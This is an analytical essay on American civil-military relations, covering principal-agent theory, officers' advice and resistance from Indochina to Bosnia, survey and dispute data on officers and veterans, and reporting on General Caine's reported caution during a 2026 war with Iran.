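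A general can also threaten to resign. One who quietly leaves because he cannot carry out a policy in good conscience deprives the leader only of his services, whereas a threat to leave in public pressures the leader to change the decision. Some scholars want officers to resign in a limited range of cases. According to *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015), the political scientist Jim Golby examined their criteria and could not find a plausible real case that met them. He also thought that encouraging officers to consider resigning would harm the advice they give beforehand, because civilians have to trust an adviser before they will listen to him. A president who expects a general to resign may stop inviting him to the meetings where he could object.

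Candid advice is not a form of resistance. A candid officer may say repeatedly that an operation is a bad idea and give a very large estimate. One test of whether he is resisting is whether he would give the same estimate if he favoured the operation, but civilians usually can't apply it because they see only the estimate he gave. A second is who hears his objection, since telling the president in private informs the decision, while telling a newspaper makes the decision politically harder. A third is what he does after losing the argument.

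### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992, but NATO did not begin a sustained bombing campaign there until August 1995. Much of the argument that the American military had escaped civilian control comes from the years between.

Powell made his opposition public during the 1992 presidential election. In "Why Generals Get Nervous", published in the *New York Times* on 8 October, he defended his reluctance to use force without a clear purpose. President George H. W. Bush did not want to intervene either, so Powell was defending his own president's policy and, on a narrow reading, doing what his civilian superior wanted. But Clinton had called for firmer action in Bosnia and was about to win the election. Powell had now told the public that limited force was a mistake, so to use it Clinton would have to overrule a famous general openly. Feaver's list of what civilians want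 includes a military that does nothing to weaken their authority in the long run, and on that ground Powell's critics have the better case.

Under Clinton, military resistance to intervening in Bosnia shifted to internal meetings, where Powell asked for a political objective and quoted troop numbers in the hundreds of thousands. NATO sent only about 60,000 troops, a third of them American, at the end of 1995, but they had an easier job than an army sent in 1993 to stop the fighting would have had. They policed a peace that the parties had already signed, after bombing and a ground offensive by Croatian and Bosnian forces had changed the balance of the war. The military's estimates could have been honest answers about the worst case and still have had the effect of a refusal, because nobody supplied an equally detailed plan for a smaller intervention.

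General Merrill McPeak, the Air Force chief of staff, disagreed with other officers and supported using force in Bosnia. Clinton could therefore have found military backing for air strikes, as Johnson had found it for a smaller deployment in Vietnam, so the Joint Chiefs' collective reluctance cannot be the only reason Clinton waited. European governments with peacekeepers in Bosnia also objected to bombing because Serb forces could retaliate against their soldiers.

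When the administration negotiated a settlement at Dayton, Ohio, in November 1995, officers focused on the terms of the mission. Don Snider, then teaching at West Point, wrote in a collection edited by Davis (1996), *Civil-Military Relations and the Not-Quite Wars of the Present and Future*, that the military got practically everything it wanted, including a clearly defined, limited mission and permissive rules on when its troops could shoot. General Wesley Clark, the senior military adviser at the talks, later confirmed that the military was trying to limit its obligations, in a passage quoted in Richard Kohn's *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States Today*. The military clearly influenced how the country intervened, though it is hard to establish how the earlier estimates affected Clinton's decision to intervene.

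### Reluctance with more than one master

Deborah Avant, a political scientist, agreed that officers in the 1990s were reluctant to use force in small conflicts but denied that they were out of control. In a short essay in Davis's collection, she attributes their reluctance to civilians, because the American military answers to both the president and Congress, who often want different things.

When the president and Congress disagree, each side wants military support, so officers can back whichever is closer to their own view. After the Civil War, military leaders sided with Congress because both wanted a more active policy of reconstruction in the South. Officers can also gain freedom when civilians agree on a goal but distrust each other's methods of supervising the military. Many members of Congress accepted President Kennedy's goal of preparing for a wider range of wars but disliked how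 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, supervised the services. This gave the Army more freedom to interpret Kennedy's call to prepare for guerrilla warfare.

Avant argues that divisions among civilians make officers cautious even if the officers have no preference of their own. After the Cold War, civilians asked for plans to act in dangerous places, without casualties, on a shrinking budget. Sometimes no plan could meet all three demands, and failing to meet any one of them would anger someone in Congress or the administration. Officers protect themselves by proposing small, well-defended steps and spelling out every drawback. This caution looks like shirking to a president who wants to act, but an officer who only wanted to avoid blame would be just as cautious.

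As evidence, Avant says that military advice on Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia tended to become public only when Congress had publicly disagreed with the president. The advice sometimes matched the president's opinion and sometimes Congress's. She adds that allies and domestic politics influenced the early decisions against force in Bosnia more than the military's reluctance did, and that civilians eventually used force in both Haiti and Bosnia despite officers' reservations. The essay covers these cases in one paragraph, so its claim about when advice became public needs support from other sources. Powell's public opposition in October 1992 only partly fits her argument, because the president he served agreed with him.

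Feaver and Avant both use the language of principals and agents, and their accounts can be combined. In Feaver's game, a second principal makes punishment less likely, because a general whom the president wants to punish may have friends in Congress. Wood makes the same point, noting that the chiefs need Senate confirmation and keep a legal right to speak to Congress, which may reward what the president would punish. The accounts differ over the remedy. If officers shirk because they expect to get away with it, a president can watch them more closely and punish them more often. If they hesitate because civilians are divided, only agreement among civilians will produce bolder advice. The best test between the accounts would be cases in which the president and Congress clearly wanted the same intervention and officers still stalled.

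Avant also answers the argument that civilians have a right to be wrong. A parliamentary system, where the same majority controls the government and the legislature, can act quickly, but it can also make mistakes quickly. The framers of the American Constitution worried more about mistakes than about delay. She thinks military wariness may be useful if it makes leaders think twice before starting a military action that the public will stop supporting before it ends, as it did in Vietnam. Her argument defends caution and candour before Congress, but not false estimates, which mislead Congress as much as they mislead the president.

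### What officers think an army is for

Feaver's game assumes a preference gap without explaining where it comes from. Budgets and safety help create the gap, as do officers' ideas about which tasks belong to a military. According to Snider, the prevailing American idea in the mid-1990s was that the armed forces exist to fight and win the nation's wars. Peacekeeping and humanitarian relief fell outside that purpose and took money from the new weapons the services wanted for the wars they expected to fight. In Bosnia, officers' sense of their role and their budgetary interest favored the same choice, so that case cannot show which mattered more.

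During the 1980s, Congress and the White House pressed the Pentagon to help stop drug smuggling at the border. The Pentagon resisted for much of the decade, arguing that this was police work, even though its funding for the task grew from about $5 million in 1982 to $1.2 billion ten years later. A military that cared only about its budget should have been more welcoming, though even the larger sum was well under 1 percent of the country's defence spending. The dispute also divided civilians. Caspar Weinberger, the civilian Secretary of Defense, called one House bill on the subject "absurd" in 1986, and after leaving office he wrote that troops should not be drug police. Similarly, *The Process Is Working* says critics mistook a more recent split between the Defense Department and the White House for one between officers and civilians.

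In 2009, officers used the same means to get more force in Afghanistan. The Army and Marine Corps had rewritten their manual on counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat guerrillas by protecting and winning over the population, and many generals now saw it as central to their work. While President Obama was deciding whether to send more troops, somebody leaked a confidential assessment in which the commander, General Stanley McChrystal, warned that the mission could fail without them. McChrystal then publicly rejected a narrower strategy that some of Obama's advisers favoured. The military preferred to send about 40,000 troops. Of the other options, one was much smaller, and the generals thought it inadequate, while the other called for about 85,000 troops, which the United States could hardly supply. Obama sent 30,000 and set a date to begin bringing them home.

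Officers can therefore use estimates, leaks and public speeches to push a leader towards escalation as well as away from war. Predicting which way they will push requires evidence about what they want, because they can use the same methods in either case.

### Honour and the fear of punishment

Many students of the military think that Feaver's game misses the main reason officers obey. Huntington and Janowitz explained obedience by professionalism, arguing that officers submit to civilians because they believe they should. Snider, writing about the generals' revolt of 2006, asks whether the armed forces are merely obedient bureaucracies or professions that society has granted autonomy because of their expertise. He thinks the answer should largely determine how senior officers behave, and he judges public dissent by its effect on the trust the profession depends on. On this view, it is ordinary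 for officers to tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying, and a model built on detection and punishment does little to explain why they do.

Feaver replies that the model includes honour. He assumes that officers care about policy (including not risking their lives needlessly and having overwhelming superiority in battle), autonomy, and honour, which includes the duty to obey. In the example above, if the dishonour of shirking is worth 3 to the officers, their gain from it falls from 4 to 1. That is less than the expected punishment of 1.8 under light monitoring, so they will work without close supervision. Professional norms then explain why civilians can often monitor lightly, and the other terms in the model explain what happens when honour is not enough.

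The reply is a good one, but it makes the theory easier to defend than to test. If officers work when punishment is unlikely, Feaver can say that their sense of honour was strong, and if they shirk, that it was weak. A fair test would compare how roughly the same officers behaved on roughly the same issue before and after the chance of detection or punishment changed, for example because of a new inspection system or a president with a reputation for firing generals. The change would affect officers guided mainly by the risk of punishment much more than those guided mainly by norms.

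Norms may also be too vague to settle the cases that matter. Feaver and Kohn (2021) write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that senior officers support the principle of civilian control but have thought little about how it works. An officer can sincerely believe in obeying civilians and also believe that writing a newspaper article, or giving an estimate with a generous margin, is part of his duty. His sense of honour then does not stop him from doing what Feaver would call shirking.

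Feaver relies on norms to explain civilians' power to punish as well as officers' preferences. He thinks this power depends on the military's willingness to accept punishment, which he finds in the United States and other advanced democracies but not everywhere. Where the military lacks that willingness, trying to discipline a general may provoke a coup, which Feaver calls the ultimate in shirking because the agent becomes the principal. Civilians who know this may not punish even the shirking they can see.

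*Agency Theory* argues that Feaver gives up on such countries too soon, because outsiders can sometimes punish the military. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. The African Union acted against Mauritania's membership after the 2005 coup, although this did not restore the old government. Both cases concern the seizure of power, which neighbours can see. A regional organisation would find it much harder to detect an inflated estimate or a slow deployment, and a weak government may have to tolerate both.

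## Do officers resist starting wars and favour escalation once in them?

American officers have usually been at least as cautious as civilians about starting wars. The evidence that they favour escalation once a war has begun is weaker. Researchers have looked for both tendencies in three kinds of evidence. Records of Cold War decisions show what officers advised, but in only a few dozen cases. Surveys of officers and civilians include many more officers, but the questions concern hypothetical wars. Data on nearly two centuries of disputes cover real conflicts but don't show who advised what.

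### Thirty Cold War decisions

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Betts 1991, first published in 1977) compares the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with that of civilian leaders in 20 American decisions about intervening abroad and ten about escalating, in crises that included Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. The chiefs disagreed among themselves about intervening, much as civilians did, whereas the militarism thesis implies that they would often have pressed reluctant civilians to fight. Betts concluded that the evidence did not support the stereotype of a "belligerent chorus of generals and admirals" intimidating peaceful civilians (quoted in Zenko, *Op-Ed Militarism*). Once American forces were fighting, however, the chiefs tended to want more force than the civilians did, and sooner.

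Robert Gates, who ran the CIA and later the Defense Department, made a stronger claim. After more than 20 years of meetings in the White House Situation Room, he wrote that "the biggest doves in Washington wear uniforms", a remark Zenko also quotes. Gates argued against some interventions, including the one in Libya in 2011, so he may have best remembered the officers who agreed with him.

Ten escalation decisions are too few to support much on their own. If officers and civilians were equally likely to be the more hawkish side in each decision, officers would still be more hawkish in at least seven of the ten about one time in six by chance. Several of the decisions also come from the same wars, with the same generals and presidents, so they are not ten independent tests. The study is more useful for what the individual cases show about why officers took the positions they did.

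### Indochina in 1954

The plan to rescue the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu shows how much the chiefs could differ. Admiral Radford's proposed air strike, code-named Vulture, would have sent up to 300 aircraft from carriers and from bases in the Philippines. Petraeus reports that, of the other chiefs, only Nathan Twining of the Air Force gave it even qualified support, and Twining opposed more than one strike. The Navy's own chief, Robert Carney, equivocated. Lemuel Shepherd, the head of the Marine Corps, called the plan an "unprofitable adventure" and said the country might lose prestige that it could recover only by sending ground troops.

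The services' interests explain part of this. The Navy and Air Force would have flown the mission, while the Army expected to fight the ground war that followed. General Ridgway's staff calculated that two divisions could arrive in 30 days and five more in the next 120, but that sending them would seriously weaken the country's commitments in Europe. But interests don't explain why Radford, an admiral, got so little help from the head of the Navy. Nor do they explain Shepherd's opposition, since the Marines had built their reputation on being first to go ashore.

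Officers with opposite beliefs also gave the same advice. Petraeus, borrowing labels from Betts, distinguishes "absolutists", who thought that Korea had shown the folly of limiting a war, from "pragmatists", who accepted limits but thought that cuts to the Army had left it unfit for a limited war in the jungle. Both groups doubted that the public would support another long war, so both gave all-or-nothing advice. A researcher who counted only their recommendations would miss that the two groups would have wanted very different things if the country had intervened.

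The garrison fell on 7 May, but the argument over intervening continued for another month. On 26 May the chiefs told the secretary of defense that Indochina was "devoid of decisive military objectives" and that sending more than token forces would be a serious diversion. The same memorandum put considerable emphasis on attacking China, the source of the communists' supplies, and on using atomic weapons if that looked militarily advantageous. It is an unusually clear example of officers advising against a war but wanting to fight it on a far larger scale if it came. However, the memorandum was a compromise between the chiefs' different views, so it may not describe what any one of them wanted.

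Their advice had less influence than is often claimed. Ridgway later wrote that the Army's analysis had played a considerable and perhaps decisive part in keeping the United States out. Historians often credit the team of experts he sent to Indochina, but Petraeus points out that it reported on 12 July, two months after the garrison at Dien Bien Phu fell. An Army paper from early April did reach the National Security Council in time, but by then President Eisenhower faced other obstacles. Congressional leaders refused to let the United States intervene alone, and Eisenhower made intervention depend on allied support, a French promise to speed up independence for the region, and the approval of Congress. Winston Churchill then declined to take part. Petraeus concludes that Eisenhower stayed out because of both the military's doubts and these political problems.

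Petraeus also quotes Betts's finding that soldiers had the most influence over interventions when they opposed them. The military could therefore have restrained the use of force even if officers argued for intervention as often as against it, because presidents gave more weight to their warnings than to their encouragement.

### Vietnam in 1965

Eleven years later, the chiefs supported the war their predecessors had warned against. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Johnson administration was choosing in late 1964 between a rapid bombing campaign against North Vietnam and a gradual one that would leave time for talks. The chiefs wanted the rapid campaign, aimed at a list of 94 targets, but the civilians chose the gradual one, which began in March 1965 as Rolling Thunder. This is the clearest case for the view that officers want force used quickly and heavily.

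The decision to send ground troops is harder to classify. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, asked for two battalions of Marines to guard the air base at Da Nang. Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon and a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs, objected that Western soldiers were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas in the jungle and that once some had arrived it would be hard to stop sending more. He was right about the second point, as Westmoreland asked in June for enough troops to bring the total to 44 battalions. On 28 July President Johnson announced that American forces in Vietnam would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, with more to follow.

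Vietnam is an important case, but whether it counts as evidence against military conservatism depends on how a researcher classifies the American decisions of 1965, which most officers supported. About 23,000 American military personnel were already in South Vietnam at the end of 1964, officially as advisers. A researcher who treats them as participants in the war will count 1965 as an escalation, while one who thinks the American war began with the bombing and the Marines will count it as an initiation, which makes the officers' support evidence against military conservatism.

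The civilians were also divided. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, backed a large deployment and recommended calling up the reserves, as the chiefs did. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued for getting out. Johnson sent the troops but refused to call up the reserves because he did not want a national debate about the war. He disagreed with the chiefs about how openly and completely the country should commit itself, the same question that had divided officers from civilians in 1954.

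According to the notes of a White House meeting on 22 July 1965, General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps, told Johnson that winning in Vietnam would take five years and 500,000 troops. He favoured going ahead. Powell's estimates for Bosnia later served as an argument for staying out, so we cannot infer an officer's preference from a high estimate alone. Greene was about right on the number of troops but too optimistic about the result.

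### What officers told a survey

In 1998 and 1999 the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of scholars at universities in North Carolina, surveyed about 4,900 Americans, including officers selected for advancement, influential civilians, and members of the public. Because everyone answered the same questions about the same hypothetical missions, the researchers could compare the groups without having to account for differences between real crises.

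Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi based much of a book on the results. A review of it, *Choosing Your Battles* (2006), reports that civilian elites were more willing to add human rights missions to the country's foreign policy, while officers preferred traditional Cold War goals. Civilians who had never served were also more willing to use force incrementally, while officers wanted to use it decisively. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, adds that the gap in willingness to intervene was especially wide when no vital national interest was at stake. He also reports that veterans answered like serving officers, so the divide was between people who had served and people who never had.

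The survey also asked for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each of three goals. CASI, a British campaign against sanctions on Iraq, circulated the answers:

| Goal | Officers | Influential civilians | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
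| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

On Taiwan, the number of deaths that officers and influential civilians would accept differed by less than 1 percent. In an article that The China Desk (1999), a blog, quotes at length, Feaver and Gelpi describe this as a broad consensus that defending the island would justify a substantial loss of life. On Congo, the officers would accept about 60 percent as many deaths as the civilians, and on Iraq about a third. The Iraq result does not fit well with the idea that officers object mainly to humanitarian missions, because keeping weapons of mass destruction from a hostile state is a traditional security goal, yet the proportional gap was largest there. One possible reason is that the Iraq mission would have meant a preventive war, which Huntington's cautious officer distrusts because it relies on a prediction.

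These figures are presumably averages, which a few extreme answers can distort. If one person in a group of a thousand says a million deaths would be acceptable, the group's average rises by 1,000, more than three times the officers' figure for Congo. Medians would be safer for comparing the groups. The public's large numbers may be due in large part to people who had no clear idea what to write. The officers probably had a firmer sense of what such numbers mean, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in familiarity rather than values.

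In the survey, which preceded the Iraq war, the public's figure for acceptable deaths in Iraq was close to 30,000. Bacevich notes that in June 2004, when fewer than 1,000 American troops had died there, a *Washington Post* poll found that seven in ten Americans considered the level of casualties unacceptable. Feaver and Gelpi argue that the public turns against wars it thinks the country is losing, whatever the number of deaths. The goal named in the survey also no longer applied by that summer, because nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. Bacevich remained unconvinced, and the episode is a good reason to read the survey answers as evidence of which missions each group values more than others, rather than as forecasts of how many deaths people will tolerate.

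*Why the Gap Matters*, in *The National Interest*, reports that many surveyed officers thought they should insist on certain military matters, not just advise on them: 50 percent for the rules on when troops may shoot, 52 percent for an exit strategy, and 63 percent for the kinds of units used. An officer who insists on an exit strategy and on choosing the units wants control over how the war is fought, but the survey answers don't show whether he would use it to ask for a larger force or for an earlier end.

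Two decades later, for *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Zwald and Berejikian (2022) surveyed 470 active-duty officers and a representative sample of the public. They asked about the proper role of military force, how much the country should engage in world affairs, how its security would change over the next decade, and the causes and costs of future conflicts. The answers confirmed parts of Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative military, but also showed differences that do not fit it.

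Zwald and Berejikian compared officers with the public, so their survey is a poor check on the Triangle Institute's earlier one, which also covered influential civilians. In the 1998 and 1999 answers about casualties, influential civilians were much closer to officers than to the public on Congo, but closer to the public on Iraq. The gap between officers and the public is therefore a poor guide to the gap between officers and the people who make decisions. Zwald and Berejikian accept that comparing elites was a sound way to study decisions, but they were studying whether society and its military are growing apart. Nobody seems to have repeated the Triangle Institute's comparison of officers with influential civilians on the same scale since the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which shaped the officers now in senior posts.

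### Veterans in government and American disputes

If veterans think like officers, a government with many veterans should behave as officers would advise. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, tested this on the militarized disputes of the United States from 1816 to 1992. They measured military opinion by the percentage of veterans in the executive branch and the legislature, and related it to whether the United States initiated a dispute and how much force it used once a dispute had begun.

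As the share of veterans rose, the country became less likely to start a dispute. Once a dispute had started, a higher share of veterans was associated with greater force. This pattern fits the theory that officers are cautious about starting wars but want to fight to win. The period studied ends before the arguments over Bosnia and Haiti made the theory popular in the 1990s, so the theory cannot simply be a description of that decade.

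The two effects work in opposite directions, so whether veterans make large conflicts rarer depends on their relative size. Suppose a government with few veterans enters 20 minor disputes and ten grave ones, and uses heavy force in 10 percent of the minor disputes and 80 percent of the grave ones, or ten times in all. A government with many veterans enters only ten of the minor disputes but all ten grave ones. If it escalates at the same rates, it uses heavy force nine times. If it escalates 30 percent of the minor disputes, it uses heavy force 11 times and has more large conflicts than the government with few veterans.

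The same example shows a weakness in the escalation result. In the case where both governments escalate each kind of dispute at the same rate, the first uses heavy force in ten of its 30 disputes (33 percent) and the second in nine of its 20 (45 percent). The second percentage is higher only because the veterans stayed out of trivial disputes, but an analyst who looked only at the percentages would conclude that veterans favour escalation.

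To rule this out, a researcher has to compare disputes that were equally serious at the start, or model the choice to enter alongside the choice of how much force to use. The second method works best with a factor that affects whether a country enters a dispute but not how hard it then fights. Such factors are hard to find, because something that makes a president reluctant to begin, such as an unpopular draft or a distant battlefield, usually affects how he fights as well. The Triangle Institute's survey gives some independent support for the escalation result, because officers preferred decisive force even when everyone was considering the same mission. But officers who prefer a large operation to a small one at the outset may not want to enlarge a war that is going badly.

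The share of veterans also changes slowly, rising after a great war and falling as that generation retires. In the 1970s about three-quarters of Congress had served. Around 2000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military-Civilian Gap*, less than a third of Congress members were veterans, and neither the president nor his secretaries of defense and state had served. The 177 years in the data therefore contain only a handful of real rises and falls, each tied to its own period. People who lived through the Civil War or the Second World War may have grown wary of fighting whether or not they served, in which case the share of veterans would reflect the mood of the whole generation.

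This problem can also work against the theory. The share of veterans was high for most of the Cold War, when the United States had troops and allies all over the world and far more occasions for disputes than in the 19th century. That alone should have produced more disputes in periods with more veterans. The opposite pattern appears only after adjusting for the country's changed position, so the result is only as reliable as that adjustment.

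Veterans are also an imperfect substitute for serving officers. A senator who spent two years as a draftee has no troops to protect, no service budget to defend and no promotion to win. If officers are cautious because a failed operation would kill their soldiers or end their careers, veterans in Congress should not share that caution, though they should if it comes from training and memory. The link between the two groups rests on Bacevich's summary of the survey, in which veterans answered like officers, and that evidence covers only one point in the late 1990s.

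Other studies have not always found the connection. *Out of the Service, Into the House* cites work on congressional votes that found no substantive gap between veterans and non-veterans. Votes in Congress also depend on party and constituents, so members' opinions could differ even where their votes do not. PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure* describes a survey of 999 civilians and 200 veterans, most of them former enlisted personnel, in which the veterans tended to be more hawkish, the opposite of the earlier finding. The civilians in that survey were not an elite, and enlisted veterans may differ from officers, so both results could be right, but together they do not support a simple rule that military service makes people reluctant to use force.

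The pattern may also be limited to countries like the United States. Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* found that states under military government start more conflicts than those under civilian control.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had reportedly warned of the risks beforehand. If he did, the start of the war fits the usual American pattern of a cautious general and a president who goes ahead. Much of the reporting on Caine since then relies on anonymous sources and should be kept separate from what he and others said or did in public.

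The bombing did not force Iran to agree to terms. CBS News' *U.S. launches more strikes on Iranian targets* reported that American forces carried out another round of strikes in June, hours after President Trump promised to hit Iran "hard". By late July Trump was considering a much larger attack. Caine told members of Congress at a public hearing that month that "airpower has its limits". This is the best evidence of his view because he said it on the record, though it is a mild remark that almost any general might make.

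CNN's anonymous sources made stronger claims, which Ynet and other outlets summarised on 8 August. One said that Caine was looking for an "off ramp". He had reportedly discussed the dangers of escalation with Vice President Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and CIA director John Ratcliffe, and had tried to agree a common position with senior officials before they met the president. Trump at first seemed ready to approve the attack, but backed away after Middle Eastern allies warned that Iran might retaliate against their oil and gas installations. If that sequence is right, the allies may have influenced Trump's decision more than Caine did.

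Caine's spokesman rejected the reports as "agenda-driven characterizations" by people who had not been present. A White House official said Caine always gave the president accurate information and a range of options. Neither said whether Caine had opposed escalation. People who want a war to end have a reason to tell reporters that the country's top general agrees with them, so the reports probably overrepresent their side of the argument.

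The Jerusalem Post's *US Gen. Dan Caine looking for alternatives to military escalation in Iran* adds less flattering details that make the story more believable. Caine was reportedly careful about how he put his doubts to Trump. At one meeting he raised problems and offered alternatives, but also assured the president that if the military had to act, "we could absolutely wreck them". A president could take that as a warning or as encouragement. Caine's concerns reportedly included dwindling stocks of important munitions, though Trump has denied that they are short.

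On these accounts, a senior officer resisted escalating a war already under way, whereas the pattern in Betts and in Gelpi and Feaver would lead us to expect him to ask for more force. The two can be reconciled if officers want either enough force to win or none. Trump had signalled that he did not want to send ground troops, so the only escalation available was more bombing, which Caine, like Ridgway in 1954, did not expect to be enough. An officer with that preference would rather withdraw than escalate.

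This explanation may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test. If officers are expected to want either more force or withdrawal, both outcomes count as confirmation, and only an officer who is content with a limited war would count against it. If Caine had proposed a larger operation and Trump had turned it down, that would suggest frustration at half measures, but none of the reports says this happened. They describe Caine looking for alternatives within the limits the president had set, which looks more like general caution.

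The reports also mention a division inside the military. According to one of CNN's sources, only parts of Central Command, the headquarters that runs operations in the Middle East, supported the July attack. Earlier wars divided officers in similar ways. In Korea, Petraeus writes, commanders in the field came to think that even the Joint Chiefs lacked the will to win. In Vietnam, Westmoreland kept asking for more troops. During the Kosovo war of 1999, General Wesley Clark, the NATO commander, pressed for attack helicopters and for planning a ground invasion while the chiefs in Washington hesitated. The National Interest describes leaks at the time from the Joint Chiefs, some of whom did not think anyone had shown that the war was in the national interest.

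A field commander has one war to win, while the chiefs have to keep forces and munitions ready for others. In October, *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) reported that officials worried the Iran war was draining scarce Patriot interceptors and weakening American power elsewhere. Officers' wish to escalate may therefore depend more on their post than on their profession. If so, studies that treat "the military" as one adviser will find it hawkish or dovish during a war depending on whether they record the commander's requests or the chiefs' advice.

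The July argument was also not between soldiers and civilians. Scripps News reported that both Caine and Vance, a former Marine, had doubts. If the theory about veterans is right, Vance should have been cautious before the war and more willing to escalate during it.

In late October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Hegseth fires the Pentagon's top military planner* (2026). Sylvia's office prepares and coordinates military plans with the chairman and the president. At the time, Trump was weighing new strikes, and a third aircraft carrier and thousands more troops were on their way to the region. Sylvia's predecessor, Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, had been forced out a year earlier after months of reported clashes with Hegseth.

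The Pentagon gave no reason for the dismissal. Cook cites an anonymous source who told ABC News that it was over a lack of confidence, while Al-Monitor's headline was *Hegseth fires Pentagon’s top strategist accused of leaks amid Iran war* (2026). Neither account establishes that Sylvia opposed new strikes, and Hegseth had by then removed or lost nearly two dozen senior military leaders, often without explanation. The dismissal therefore does not prove that the administration punishes caution.

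The removal of officers for unstated reasons complicates the use of this war as a test. Officers who have watched colleagues lose their posts may soften their advice, and the replacements may owe their promotion to views closer to the president's. Either effect would narrow the visible gap between officers and civilians without changing what most officers think. The same problem affects the older studies to some degree, since presidents have always chosen their chiefs.

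By late November the war had killed 23 Americans, and there was no settlement. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Senate rejected a war-powers resolution by 51 votes to 48. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that "we'll see what happens after January 1". The *New York Times* had reported that he was considering another extensive round of strikes. At the start of December, Caine's advice on those strikes was still private, as was his advice from July.

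## Does officers' caution come from service, combat or civilian oversight?

A leader who replaces a general with another kind of adviser may lose the general's caution, depending on where it comes from. If cautious people choose military careers, the leader could find the same trait by hiring similar people. If service or combat teaches caution, an adviser without that experience would have to learn it some other way. If officers are cautious because civilians punish them for failed operations, that caution would disappear in a country where generals are accountable to nobody, and an adviser with no career to lose, human or machine, would also lack it.

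Researchers have looked for the source in leaders' biographies, in veterans' opinions and votes, and in comparisons between countries under civilian and military rule.

### Leaders who served and leaders who fought

Horowitz and Stam's 2014 study, the largest of leaders' backgrounds, covers more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They thought that people debating military conservatism and the militarism thesis had confused the effects of training with those of combat. They expected the leaders most ready to fight to be those who served but never saw combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II, because training had made them comfortable with force and they had not experienced the harm it does. The results roughly matched this prediction, except that former rebels were also unusually likely to start disputes.

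The 2012 working version of the study estimates the chance that a leader starts a militarized dispute in a given year, after adjusting for the country's power, its type of government and other factors. Horowitz and Stam count anyone who took part in a rebel movement or a coup as a rebel.

| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Service with combat | 13% |
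| Rebel | 17% |
| Service without combat | 18% |
| Rebel, and service without combat | 24% |

Before rounding, service without combat raises the chance by 55 percent compared with no service. It also nearly doubles the odds of starting a war.

Leaders with combat experience were significantly less likely to start disputes than leaders who had served without it, but no less likely than leaders who had never served. Combat seems to cancel the extra belligerence that comes with service. This result is weaker than Gelpi and Feaver's for the United States, where more veterans in government meant fewer new disputes. It also doesn't support the popular idea that "chicken hawks", leaders with no military experience, are the most dangerous.

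The adjustments matter a great deal for combat veterans. In the raw data, they started disputes in 21.5 percent of the yearly records, compared with 24.1 percent for leaders who served without combat and 14 percent for those who never served. Much of the combat veterans' high rate is probably because powerful countries fight more often and so have more combat veterans to choose as leaders. The classification is also rough. Horowitz and Stam counted a leader as a combat veteran if he had been in a war zone and at risk of death, because requiring firm evidence that he had come under fire would have left almost half the data uncoded. Some of these "combat veterans" may have seen little fighting, and such errors would tend to hide a real difference between them and leaders who served without combat.

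Horowitz and Stam expected combat to have a different effect where civilians have little control over the military. They argue that violence is often the way to power in such countries, so the veterans who become leaders tend to be those whom combat made more aggressive. Their results support this. In strict autocracies, leaders with combat experience were about 8 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who never served. Combat veterans were also more likely to start disputes in military regimes after 1945.

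In the same analysis, the main finding about service without combat also comes mostly from autocracies. Among leaders who had not also been rebels, such service raised the chance of a dispute by about 15 points in autocracies and by about 1 point, give or take about 5, in all other countries. Horowitz and Stam use George W. Bush, who served in the National Guard without seeing combat, as an example of the dangerous type, but their dispute data include only one year of his presidency. For democracies, the study provides little evidence that service without combat makes a leader more warlike, though it can't rule out a moderate effect.

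### Did countries choose these leaders because they expected a fight?

A country that expects disputes may prefer a leader with a military background, who would then seem to cause them even if they would have happened anyway. Horowitz and Stam test for this in several ways, and the result for service holds up better than the result for combat.

One test compares leaders who took over after their predecessor died in office of natural causes. When a vice president succeeds a president this way, the timing has nothing to do with an approaching war, and voters probably paid less attention to the vice president's record. Among these successors, those who had served without seeing combat had almost three times the odds of starting a dispute as those who had never served. Combat veterans had nearly twice the odds of those who had never served, though this estimate is less certain.

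Another test looks only at countries that had been free of disputes for five years and so had less reason to want a soldier in charge. In these countries, a leader's military service without combat roughly doubled the odds of starting a dispute, and service with combat had almost the same effect. Horowitz and Stam suggest that in a peaceful country, a change to any leader with military experience makes some disputes more likely. They may be right, but combat still made little difference in the samples they chose to reduce selection bias.

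They also try to predict which leaders would have served, using facts that should have no other connection to later disputes. One is whether the country had conscription when the leader was 18, a sensible choice because that was decades earlier and outside the leader's control. Another is whether the leader came to power irregularly, for example in a coup. This is harder to defend, because a leader who has just seized power may start or avoid foreign conflicts for reasons unrelated to his military service. In a separate analysis in the study's appendix, irregular entry is itself weakly linked to starting fewer disputes.

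The most reassuring check compares leaders within the same country, which removes lasting differences between countries. The odds of starting a dispute were still about a third higher for leaders who had served without seeing combat than for leaders who had never served. The estimated difference for combat veterans was smaller, and the true difference could easily be zero.

### What combat teaches, and to whom

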